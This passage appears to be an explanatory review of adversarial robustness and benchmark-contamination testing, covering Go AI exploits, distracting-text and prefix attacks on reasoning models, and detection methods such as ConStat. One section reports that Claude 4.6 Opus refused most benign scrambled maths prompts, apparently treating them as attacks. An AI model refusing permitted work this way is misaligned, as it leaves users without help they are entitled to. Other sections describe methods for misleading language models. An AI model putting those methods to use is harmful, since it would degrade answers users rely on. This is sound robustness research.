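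*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. The program loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by inducing it to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring without KataGo recognizing the threat. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. A later version still won when KataGo searched up to 10 million visits per move. One of the researchers learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

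KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that works on ordinary groups but not on those that form large rings. That method would be a learned function that fails on one kind of group. A shortage of stored positions cannot explain the failure, since KataGo plays very well in many other positions that were not in its training data.

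Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its training games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. For the third, they replaced KataGo's network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

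| Defence | Games won by a new attacker at 65,536 visits per move |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo network of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

Training on ring positions made KataGo almost immune to the original attacker, and the nine-round defender lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. More search also helped that defender, cutting another new attacker's win rate from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. However, new attackers often needed only a small fraction of the computing power used to train the defender, and most of them found another form of the ring attack.

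These new forms of the attack differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. Human players find the differences subtle and the attack no harder to stop, but the defended programs stopped one form and lost to the next. The TRADES networks in Hagai and Weiss's image tests similarly resisted the attack they had trained on much better than a different one.

The Go attacks are long sequences of moves that a program found by training against KataGo, so they are worst-case inputs. Ordinary opponents seldom find them. KataGo's losses are therefore weak evidence of how it would respond if someone moved one stone at random.

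### Language models and irrelevant text

Some language models cannot be mere tables of answers, because they have solved problems that nobody had solved before. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of a conjecture from 1979. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Fast methods exist for determinants of any size. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that Anthropic's model Claude proved that no method using only additions and multiplications is comparably fast for permanents. Both companies also released versions of their proofs that a computer can check line by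 line.

No training text could have contained these proofs. A model that can produce one may still have memorized a particular benchmark's answers, but that may not be why it fails after small edits.

Attackers can find short texts that mislead reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) searched for harmful prefixes with full access to each model's internals. A prefix of five tokens, the word fragments that language models read, lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy on the grade-school problems of GSM8K from 77.3% to 61.4%. On the easier MultiArith problems, the same model's accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%, while that of CODI, which reasons in internal numbers instead of written steps, fell from 98% to 7%.

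Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for irrelevant sentences that would mislead a model on any problem. They had GPT-4o rewrite 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 could solve, making up to 20 attempts at each until V3 gave a wrong answer. V3 got 574 of them (35%) wrong. DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, also got 114 of those 574 rewritten problems wrong. Human checkers found that only 60% of the modified problems they examined had kept their original meaning.

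Repeated attempts also produce some failures by chance. A model that erred at random on 2% of attempts would fail at least once in 20 attempts on a third of problems. The 35% therefore does not measure how often one irrelevant sentence misleads V3.

Rajeev and colleagues took three sentences from the successful attacks and added them, unchanged, to 225 other problems. One was general advice about saving money, one was a fact about how much cats sleep, and one was a question suggesting a wrong answer. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the 4.5% includes every problem that R1 got wrong with at least one of the three sentences. If errors were random, three sentences that had no effect would produce a rate of about 4.4% when counted the same way.

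The results for single sentences are a better guide. Individually, the sentences multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0, and the misleading question had the largest effect. The sentence about cats appears to be the one that had no effect on R1, although according to the paper's abstract it more than doubles the chance of an error. Doubling a 1.5% error rate on 225 problems also adds only about three errors. R1 was therefore far less fragile to a fixed irrelevant sentence than V3 was to a search tailored to each problem.

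Irrelevant text can cause more errors when it resembles the problem. In the pencil problem, a tester might add that Maria's brother owns 7 pencils, but the answer is still 39. *DAGGER* (2026) tested such distractions on Bengali versions of two sets of word problems. The accuracy of reasoning models fell by between 14.2 and 19.9 percentage points. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model without special training in reasoning, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one of the sets. Statements about a person or thing related to the main one caused the most errors. These edits, like the irrelevant clauses in the benchmark GSM-NoOp, are closer to ordinary edits than a prefix found by search is, but they are still designed to mislead, because the model must decide which numbers to use.

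### Unusual formatting

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) changed the layout of problems without changing the mathematics. They applied 13 fixed transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students. Some transformations reversed the order of the words or letters, some alternated the words of two different problems, and some wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. For nearly all the transformations, the prompt included plain-English instructions for recovering the original. Each of eight models tried every problem at least eight times.

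The average loss of accuracy varied enormously:

- GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%.
- Two smaller models with public weights, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B, lost 47% and 53%.
- Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mainly because it refused to process most of the prompts that involved rearranged symbols.

Claude and Nemotron look similar on accuracy alone, but Claude's refusals don't show whether it can solve the problems. Golikov and colleagues suspect that Claude's safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack.

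They conclude that the reasoning of the models with public weights is overfitted to standard formatting. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1% on the same two layouts. However, these edits are not small, and they add the task of unscrambling the text. If a model cannot do that, its score does not measure whether it can solve the problem.

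High accuracy on this benchmark does not rule out memorization either. A model that follows the decoding rule recovers the original problem word for word and can then look up a stored answer, much as a normalising table does. Most of the models were released after both competitions, so their training data could have included the problems.

Golikov and colleagues also ran an experiment that required no decoding. They gave the models several unrelated problems in one prompt, all in their normal wording, and scored only the last. Every model with public weights did worse on that problem when others came before it. The researchers examined some of these models and found that the middle and later layers still directed 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems while working on the last one. The wording of the final problem had not changed, so a failure to match edited wording cannot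 explain these errors.

Language models can also answer the same prompt differently from one attempt to the next, and a tester may mistake this for an effect of the edit. Cox and colleagues separate the two by asking for several answers to each of several paraphrases. They divide the total variation in the answers into the part between paraphrases and the part within each paraphrase, then calculate

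prompt sensitivity = variation between paraphrases / total variation

If the total is 0.5 and differences between paraphrases account for 0.1, the ratio is 0.2, and most of the apparent instability would occur without any edit.

### People and reworded puzzles

How well people solve a problem can also depend strongly on its description. In *Why Are Some Problems Hard?*, Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) studied versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In some versions, monsters pass globes of different sizes to one another. In others, the monsters keep their globes but make them grow or shrink. The versions are isomorphic, meaning that every position and legal move in one corresponds to exactly one in the other. With three discs or three globes, each version has 27 possible positions.

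The hardest version took people about 16 times as long to solve as the easiest, even though both had the same number of positions to explore. Kotovsky and colleagues attributed the difference largely to how difficult the rules were to learn and apply. Solvers who had to concentrate on whether a move was legal had little capacity left for planning ahead.

The solvers are unlikely to have relied on memorized solutions, since they had to work out their moves, and did so slowly in the harder versions. Nobody searched for rewordings that would confuse a particular person. But the rewordings were much larger than a change of name, and they mainly affected how long people took, whereas most tests of language models measure accuracy.

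## Language models deliberately trained on the test

Researchers can measure how often a perturbation test is right by running it on models whose training history they know. They fine-tune (further train) a language model on the items of a public benchmark and check whether the test flags it. They also run the test on models that never saw the items, to see how often it wrongly flags them. The best-known experiments of this kind used small models from 2023, mainly Meta's Llama 2 and Microsoft's Phi-2. Several groups have since tested newer models.

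### How ConStat works

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, turned the comparison between original and altered items into a statistical test. It compares a model's score on the original benchmark with its score on a similar one, the reference benchmark. The two may differ in difficulty, so ConStat uses other models to work out what score on the original to expect. It has five steps:

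1. Score the suspect model on both benchmarks.
2. Score about 20 reference models on both, and add an imaginary model that guesses at random.
3. Sort the reference models' scores on each benchmark separately. Pair the lowest score on one with the lowest on the other, the next lowest with the next lowest, and so on, then fit a smooth curve through the pairs. The curve, H, converts a score on the reference benchmark into an expected score on the original.
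4. Subtract the expected score from the actual one.
5. Repeat the calculation many times on random resamples of the items and the reference models. This procedure, called bootstrapping, shows how much the result varies by chance and yields a p-value, the probability of so large an excess if the model were clean.

The quantity of interest is

excess = score on the original − H(score on the reference)

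In the paper's example, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark and 72% on the original. Reference models that also score 60% on the reference benchmark score about 37% on the original, so this model's excess is 35 points, with a p-value of 0.01%. Subtracting 60 from 72 gives only 12 points because the original benchmark is much harder than the reference.

Dekoninck and colleagues use three kinds of reference benchmark and give the excess a different name for each.

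| Reference benchmark | Name of the excess | What the model fails to do |
|---|---|---|
| The original items in new wording | Syntax-specific contamination | Solve the same items when the wording changes |
| New items in the style of the original | Sample-specific contamination | Solve comparable items it has not seen |
| A different benchmark for the same task | Benchmark-specific contamination | Do equally well on a related test |

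GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reworded items and the new items. An exact-match table would show an excess against all three references. A memorizer that recognises paraphrases would show no excess against the reworded items but a large excess against the new items.

A model scoring higher on one benchmark than its score on a different benchmark would predict is much weaker evidence of stored answers. Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than predicted from its score on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the format explains this. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while MathQA is multiple-choice and requires an immediate answer, which puts a small model trained for reasoning at a disadvantage.

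### The control study

To test ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2 and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on four benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU, ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible ending for a passage). They trained each model on half of one benchmark and kept the other half to measure how much the training had actually inflated the model's score.

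Of the 70 models trained, nine were excluded because their training ended during a sudden jump in error. Of the remaining 61, 46 had trained on the actual items and 15 on rephrasings of them. The check against reworded items flagged 41 of the 46, or 89%. The check against new items flagged 60 of the 61, or 98%.

The best earlier method, which looks for unusually high word probabilities, caught 85% and 71% of the same two groups, but only after the researchers had tuned its threshold on items they knew to be clean. An outside tester could not do this. The one earlier method that needed no such tuning caught 22% and 16%.

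The table below gives the results for Llama 2 on GSM8K, which show what testing with reworded items fails to detect. Scores are percentages on the original wording of the items used in training, and excesses are in percentage points. "True excess" is the difference between the score on those items and the score on the half not used in training.

| Training | Score | True excess | Excess against reworded items | Excess against new items |
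|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual items, five passes | 92.1 | 79.4 | 40.4 | 82.8 |
| Actual items, one pass | 25.2 | 7.9 | 5.4 | 11.9 |
| Actual items, one pass, mixed with other data | 69.8 | 50.7 | 32.4 | 57.0 |
| Rephrased items, five passes | 64.6 | 50.4 | −6.8 | 55.7 |
| Rephrased items, one pass, mixed with other data | 40.5 | 20.7 | −4.5 | 25.7 |

The model in the top row had memorized test items, yet rewording them revealed only about half of the inflation in its score. It still solved many reworded items that it could not have solved without training on the test, so it was matching items approximately. For the GSM8K models flagged by the paraphrase check, the excess estimated by comparison with new items was on average 2.28 times as large as the excess estimated by comparison with reworded ones.

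Models trained on rephrasings passed the paraphrase check. The four trained on rephrased GSM8K items all did slightly better on the reworded items than expected, but the check using new items caught all four. The paraphrase check also missed two Phi-2 models trained on actual GSM8K items, one for a single pass and one at a low learning rate, whose true excesses were 9 and 6 points. Dekoninck and colleagues point out that light exposure and rephrased items are both more likely in practice than five passes over the exact test. The 89% therefore probably overstates how many contaminated models a paraphrase check would catch outside the laboratory.

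### False alarms

Dekoninck and colleagues also tested each reference model against the others. After they corrected for the number of tests, the paraphrase check flagged none of the models on any of the four benchmarks. The check with new items produced four flags, with excesses between 3 and 8 points. One was for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on HellaSwag, where Meta itself had reported contamination. Nobody outside the companies knows which of these models are clean, so the paraphrase check may have passed some models that had memorized test items along with those that had not.

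Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on simulated models known to be uncontaminated, running 1,000 comparisons in each of several scenarios. ConStat's p-values were well calibrated, so a 5% threshold would flag about 5% of clean models. A simpler test that directly compared a model's scores on the original and reference benchmarks gave many false positives when the original was even slightly easier.

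The simulations cannot show what happens with a fragile learner, because every clean model in them is equally able on both benchmarks. Any simulated model that is less able on the reference benchmark counts as contaminated, since Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as inflated performance that does not generalize, regardless of how it arose. Flagging a fragile learner is correct under that definition, but it is a false alarm for a tester who wants to know whether the model stored the answers. The correction curve only partly prevents such false alarms, because it allows for the difficulty that rewording adds for typical models but not for a model that is unusually sensitive to wording.

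Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, reanalysed the answers that Dekoninck and colleagues had released. Their simpler measure was a model's accuracy on the original items minus its accuracy on the paraphrases, less the same gap for the Llama 2 model before fine-tuning. It flagged between 62% and 75% of the models trained on actual items, depending on the training settings, and none of the eight trained on paraphrases. Comparing paraphrases with new items did reveal the models trained on paraphrases. Their accuracy was 33 points higher on the paraphrases, after subtracting the corresponding gap for Llama 2 before fine-tuning.

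The measure also cleared both control models, which had trained only on the benchmark's official training questions. Two models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A test that wrongly flagged 30% of clean models would still clear both about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

Subtracting the clean model's gap was essential on HellaSwag. Even Llama 2 models with no fine-tuning lost about 21 points on the paraphrases, as much as models deliberately trained on the test, because rewording the endings had made the questions harder. A tester who looked only at the raw drop would have concluded that almost every model had memorized HellaSwag.

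Xiao and Cheng then applied the measure to 47 public models from the Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 generation and earlier. Only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark stood out against both paraphrases and new items. The largest excess was 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K compared with paraphrases. Because they measured each model against the group median, they would not have detected contamination that all 47 shared equally.

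### Models trained only on paraphrases

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, had already shown that a model can score much higher on a test after training on reworded versions of its items. They used a language model to reword the items, fine-tuned Llama 2 and its programming version, CodeLlama, on the reworded items, and tested both models on the originals. One of the three benchmarks they used, HumanEval, consists of short Python programming problems.

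| Model | Benchmark | Before (%) | After training on paraphrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 14.6 | 86.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| CodeLlama 13B | HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 45.3 | 82.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 |

GPT-4, then the leading model, scored 67.0% on HumanEval. On GSM8K and MMLU, the untrained models received five worked examples before each question, while the trained models received none. This makes the comparison slightly uneven, but the gains are far too large for that to matter much.

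One GSM8K problem in the paper is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, which earns her $18. In the paraphrase the ducks "produce" the eggs and Janet has three for her "morning meal", but every quantity is the same.

A model that has stored the answer 18 with the paraphrase can answer the original if it recognises that both texts pose the same problem. This takes skill with language, which Llama 2 already had, but no arithmetic. If the model matches texts the way a nearest-neighbour memorizer does, it will also answer many other rewordings correctly, because they are much closer to the stored paraphrase than to any item with a different answer.

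Yang and colleagues scored their models only on problems whose paraphrases the models had trained on, so their results alone cannot show whether the models had also learned to solve such problems. In the ConStat experiments, the Llama 2 model trained for five passes on rephrased GSM8K items scored 64.6% on the originals of those items but only about 14% on the half of the benchmark it had not trained on. It had stored answers and gained little or no general ability at word problems.

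Yang and colleagues did not test their models on problems with changed numbers, but they found pairs of problems in GSM8K's training and test sets that differ only in names and numbers. In one test problem, Emil is 19 and, when he turns 24, will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The father will then be 48 and the brother 12, so the answer, the sum of their current ages, is 43 + 7 = 50. In the matching training problem, Diane is 16 now and 30 at the later date, and the answer is 47. A model that answered 47 to the problem about Emil would be making an old-answer error. Yang and colleagues expected that models trained on such pairs would tend to memorize solutions and generalize poorly, but they left the question open.

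Paraphrases of test items also turn up in ordinary training data. In MATH, a collection of competition problems, one test problem is to count the three-digit positive integers that are multiples of 11, and one training problem is to count the positive three-digit numbers divisible by 11. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a recent model whose developers publish that data. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of their CodeForces competition problems. They defined equivalents broadly, to include more general problems whose solution also solves the test item. A paraphrase check is least able to detect this sort of exposure.

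### Tests on newer models

In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with ten models of 3 to 34 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They ran three contamination detectors and kept only the models that passed all of them. They then fine-tuned each model on each of five benchmarks and applied up to 20 kinds of edit.

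They compared results item by item. One measure, fidelity, is the share of items on which a clean model's result stays the same after the edit. Another, resistance, is the share of edited items on which the contaminated model gets the same result as its clean version. If an edit removed the benefit of memorization, resistance would be close to 100%.

The table below restates both measures for ARC as the percentage of results that differ, averaged over the ten models. The contaminated models had trained on the test three times.

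| Edit | Clean model, before and after the edit | Clean and contaminated models, edited items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.0 |
| Typing errors | 8.7 | 12.2 |
| Changed sentence structure | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Synonyms | 9.4 | 9.8 |
| Translation into Chinese | 19.8 | 12.0 |
| New questions on basic facts and ideas from the originals | 23.4 | 2.4 |

Training on the test changed the results on 13.0% of the items when they were unedited and 12.2% when they contained typing errors, so most of the effect of memorization remained after the edit. None of the 16 answer-preserving edits and combinations of edits significantly reduced the effect on all the benchmarks, but writing new questions removed most of it.

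Small edits can also change the results of clean models, so sensitivity to them can raise false alarms. Between 9% and 10% of clean models' results on ARC changed after small edits that should not have mattered, and substituting synonyms changed about 14% on GSM8K. These changes need not lower the overall score, because some turn wrong answers into right ones. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models often fail a question in its original wording and then answer a paraphrase correctly, which memorization of the original cannot explain.

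A tester who keeps only the problems a model originally solved will miss those it solves only after rewording. Suppose a clean model solves 70 of 100 problems, and replacing words with synonyms makes it fail seven of those but solve seven others. Its total score is still 70, but the tester sees it solve only 63 of the original 70, a 10% loss, even though it memorized nothing. ConStat avoids this error by scoring all the problems.

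Changing the correct answer gave a much clearer signal in an experiment on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) edited the image but left the question unchanged. In one example, they replaced a speed-limit sign with another, which changed the correct option from B to C. Their rule flags any model that scores lower on the edited images than on the originals.

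On the benchmark MMStar, the clean Qwen2-VL-7B scored 62% on the original images and 78% on the edited ones, which were somewhat easier. After three passes over the original test, the most heavily affected version scored 99% on the originals and 56% on the edited images. Every model trained on paraphrased questions also lost accuracy on the edited images. The smallest loss, by a version of LLaVA-v1.5-7B, was only about one point, or six images, but it still looks suspicious because the clean version gained more than 31 points on the same edited images. Rotating the answer options instead of editing the images gave an inconsistent signal.

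These results fit a nearest-neighbour memorizer, which should tolerate a paraphrase but fail when the answer changes. They are weaker evidence about false alarms, because the researchers had few clean models to test and the easier images could have hidden a drop in a fragile learner's score. If the edited items were no easier than the originals, a tester would be more likely to wrongly flag such a model.

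New items are also an imperfect reference, because training on a benchmark can raise accuracy on items the model has not seen. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories, together with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the trained and untrained halves, whether the training used exact items or equivalents in different words. Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 still gained 10 to 11 points on MuSR items they had not trained on when equivalents made up only four in 10,000 training items, the estimated natural rate.

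ConStat's check against new items could miss such a gain, because the model does equally well on items it has seen and comparable ones it has not. But a model that improves on unseen items has learned more than stored answers, even if what it learned applies only to that style of problem. The gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, though the comparison for MuSR was poor because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related test. A benchmark score can therefore be inflated even when the model is not using a lookup table.

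### What a flag is worth

The detection rates above give the probability of a flag if the model is contaminated. A tester wants the reverse, the probability that the model is contaminated if the check flags it. This also depends on how common contamination is and how often clean models are flagged:

P(contaminated given a flag) = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the share of models that are contaminated before any test, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate.

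Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are contaminated, a prior of 10%. The check flags 89 of the contaminated models, given ConStat's 89% hit rate on reworded items. It also flags 45 of the 900 clean models, given the nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. Of the 134 flagged models, 89 are contaminated, or about 66%. The likelihood ratio is 0.89/0.05, or about 18.

If many of the clean models were fragile learners and raised the false-alarm rate to 30%, the check would flag 270 clean models along with the same 89 contaminated ones. A flagged model would then have only a 25% chance of being contaminated, and the likelihood ratio would fall to about 3. Nobody has measured a 30% rate for ConStat, but this assumed rate shows how strongly the conclusion depends on the false-alarm rate, which testers seldom know.

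The hit rate is also uncertain. It would fall to 44.5% if half of the contaminated models had trained only on paraphrases and the check caught none of those models. The table shows all four combinations, each with a prior of 10%.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Contaminated if flagged | Contaminated if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 5% | 66% | 1.3% |
| 89% | 30% | 25% | 1.7% |
| 44.5% | 5% | 50% | 6.1% |
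| 44.5% | 30% | 14% | 8.1% |

In the bottom row, the test hardly changes the initial estimate of 10% in either direction. These calculations treat all flags alike, but an excess of 35 points is much stronger evidence than one that barely passes the threshold, provided the tester has ruled out unusual sensitivity to wording.

Testing many models also raises the chance of a false alarm. At a 5% threshold, 12 clean models have a 46% chance of producing at least one. *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark built from olympiad problems, applied a check of this kind to 12 models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 4.0 points higher on the original wording than on the rephrased version, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. That difference is statistically significant on its own, but it was no longer significant once the researchers divided the threshold by the number of models tested.

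## Memorizing and reasoning in the same model: the Knights and Knaves experiments

A model that trains on test items may both memorize their answers and get better at solving similar items. To measure the two effects separately, a researcher needs many new items that are about as hard as the old ones. ConStat used another language model to write its new items, but an ordinary program can write and solve logic puzzles.

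Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) used Knights and Knaves puzzles in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*. Each character in a puzzle is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Each makes a statement, and the solver must work out who is which.

### A two-person puzzle and its edits

In one of the puzzles, the inhabitants are Oliver and Jacob.

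- Oliver's statement is "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave."
- Jacob's statement is "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight", which means that the two are of the same kind.

Suppose Oliver is a knave. If Jacob is a knight, his claim that the two are the same kind is false, but knights never lie. If Jacob is a knave, his claim is true, but knaves never tell the truth. Both cases are contradictions, so Oliver must be a knight. His statement is then true, which makes Jacob a knave. This is consistent, because Jacob's claim is then false.

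The program that generates the puzzles checks every combination of roles (4 for two people, 256 for eight) and keeps only puzzles with exactly one solution. It can also edit a puzzle's logic by replacing one person's statement or changing part of it, and it looks for an edit that gives a different solution.

| Version | Oliver's statement | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave | Oliver is a knight, Jacob a knave |
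| One part changed | Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knight | Both are knights |
| Whole statement replaced | If Oliver is a knight then Jacob is a knight | Both are knights |

These edits change the answer. Xie and colleagues also edited the language without changing the logic. They gave the characters unusual names such as Zephyr, renamed the roles with pairs such as "saint" and "sinner", or reordered the statements. Another edit swapped the roles, so that knaves tell the truth and knights lie.

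### The memorization score

Xie and colleagues combined two quantities. Accuracy is the share of puzzles that the model solves in their original form. The consistency ratio is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after an edit. The memorization score, which they call LiMem, is

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 40 of those 90 after an edit, its accuracy is 0.9 and its consistency ratio is 40/90, or about 0.44. Its score is 0.9 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.5, which is the share of all puzzles that it solved only in their original form, (90 − 40)/100.

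Without accuracy in the formula, a model that guesses could look like a perfect memorizer. Suppose it gets 2 of 100 puzzles right by luck and fails both after the edit. Its consistency ratio is 0, so 1 minus the ratio is 1, the highest possible value. Multiplying by the accuracy of 0.02 lowers the score to 0.02. But a model that solves 90 of the puzzles and still solves 88 of those after the edit also scores 0.02, so a low score is a sign of reasoning only if accuracy is high.

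A high LiMem score doesn't always come from storage. The fragile learner that fell from 90 correct answers to 60 stored nothing but would score 0.3, so LiMem needs a fresh-item control too. The consistency ratio is better than LiMem for comparing seen and unseen puzzles, because a model usually solves fewer unseen puzzles, which alone can lower its LiMem.

### Scores after fine-tuning

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, separately for each puzzle size from two to eight people. Each training set had 1,000 puzzles, except the two-person set, which had 200 because few different puzzles of that size exist. Some training runs used only the puzzles and their answers, and others added step-by-step solutions written by a program. They trained Llama for up to 50 passes through its puzzles in the main experiments, and GPT-4o mini for five.

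The puzzles were hard for the models of 2024. Without fine-tuning, no model tested except OpenAI's o1 solved more than 70% of the two-person puzzles or 11% of the eight-person ones.

After fine-tuning, GPT-4o mini, the more capable of the two models, solved nearly all its training puzzles for some puzzle sizes, including three and five people. Memorization scores on the training puzzles rose with the number of people, reaching about 50% for eight-person puzzles. GPT-4o mini generally had lower memorization scores than Llama.

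Edits to the logic produced higher memorization scores than edits to the wording. Xie and colleagues infer that the models' language skills let them handle reworded puzzles. Both a nearest-neighbour memorizer and an unreliable solver that had memorized nothing would show this pattern. A logic edit creates a new problem, and a model that can solve only half of all eight-person puzzles will fail many of the edited ones. After a rewording, the model needs the same reasoning as before, so it is more likely to succeed again.

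Comparing training puzzles with unseen ones gives better evidence of storage. For puzzles with five or eight people, the consistency ratio was generally higher on unseen puzzles than on training puzzles. A model that was merely fragile should be about equally inconsistent on both. For puzzles with three people, the two ratios were similar, so failures after an edit are weak evidence of storage at that size.

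### When knights become liars

Swapping the roles had by far the largest effect. The models solved almost none of the swapped puzzles, and Llama's memorization score rose to about 80%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models may have kept the ordinary idea of a knight as honourable and disregarded the new rule. They describe this edit as somewhat adversarial and base their main analysis on the other edits.

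In the swapped version of the example, Oliver still tells the truth and Jacob still lies, so the correct answer is that Oliver is a knave and Jacob a knight. A model will call Oliver a knight if it recalls its stored answer, but also if it works out correctly who is lying and keeps using "knight" to mean a truth-teller. Counting how often a model gives the old answer therefore cannot distinguish recall from correct reasoning with the old labels.

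Training may also teach a model to ignore the rule. Every ordinary training puzzle defined knights as truth-tellers, so the model never needed to use the definition. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of failure in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They fine-tuned models on prompts that always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested them on prompts that assigned a number to each move.

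To test whether the models could still choose good moves, Lin and colleagues added a version in which the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring accepted only the old words. The table gives a Qwen model's success rates in percent.

| Training | Usual words | Numbers | Prompt asks for numbers, scoring accepts the old words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, same words in every prompt | 98 | 0 | 93 |
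| Fine-tuning, random words for the moves in each prompt | 91 | 89 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning after brief fine-tuning | 90 | 69 | 0 |

The model in the top row failed every puzzle that required numbers in the answer, although it could nearly always work out the solution. Its memorization score for this edit would be close to 1, even though it failed because it had not learned to follow the instructions. Varying the words during training almost eliminated the problem.

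The 80% is a poor measure of storage, whichever explanation is right. A control with unseen puzzles would help here too. If the model also fails those when the roles are swapped, the cause must be the word or the model's failure to read the rule.

### Learning alongside storage

Xie and colleagues found that as models memorized more of their training puzzles, they also got better at puzzles outside the training set, even when they were trained only on final answers. Fine-tuning on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on the other sizes too, with the largest gains on puzzles of up to six people.

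The clearest case came from a larger training set of 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers only. GPT-4o mini went from solving almost no unseen eight-person puzzles to solving 52%, and it reached about 90% on puzzles with four or five people. Stored answers cannot explain these results, because the training set contains only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^24 possible eight-person puzzles, and an eight-person answer does not solve a five-person puzzle. Random guessing cannot explain them either, since it would solve only one in 256 eight-person puzzles. The model must have learned some method, though Xie and colleagues leave open whether it is general or a set of shortcuts that work on certain puzzles.

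During training the memorization score rose, while the share of solved puzzles that the model failed after an edit fell. Both could happen because accuracy was rising too. Suppose a model at first solves 40 of 100 training puzzles and still solves 10 of those after an edit. It fails the edited version of three-quarters of the puzzles it solved, and its score is 0.3. Later it solves all 100 and still solves 50 after the edit. The share it fails has dropped to half, but its score has risen to 0.5. The model now relies on memorized answers for more puzzles than before, and it can also work out more of them.

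In the final version of their paper, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) added a second benchmark, based on Zebra puzzles, and reached the same conclusions.

Other evidence suggests that how much a model memorizes need not affect how well it handles new items. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method with an adjustable pressure to memorize. Raising the pressure from its lowest to its highest setting left accuracy on unseen items stable for every model and benchmark tested. An additional experiment applied small edits to SWAG, a test of choosing plausible continuations, but was inconclusive about whether sensitivity to the edits changed with the pressure to memorize.

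### Probes and wrong answers

Xie and colleagues looked for reasoning inside Llama using probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. They showed the model a puzzle followed by a claim such as "Oliver is a knight", using 200 true and 200 false claims. At each layer, they fitted a linear classifier to separate the true claims from the false ones.

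In the models fine-tuned on answers only, the classifier was nearly perfect around the 14th or 15th layer. For puzzles with more people, its accuracy passed 85% only at later layers, as one would expect if the model were working through more statements. Fitting and scoring a classifier on the same claims inflates its accuracy, so the comparison with Llama before fine-tuning is more informative. Accuracy on that model was usually below 90%. Even if a classifier shows that information is present, the model may not use it to answer.

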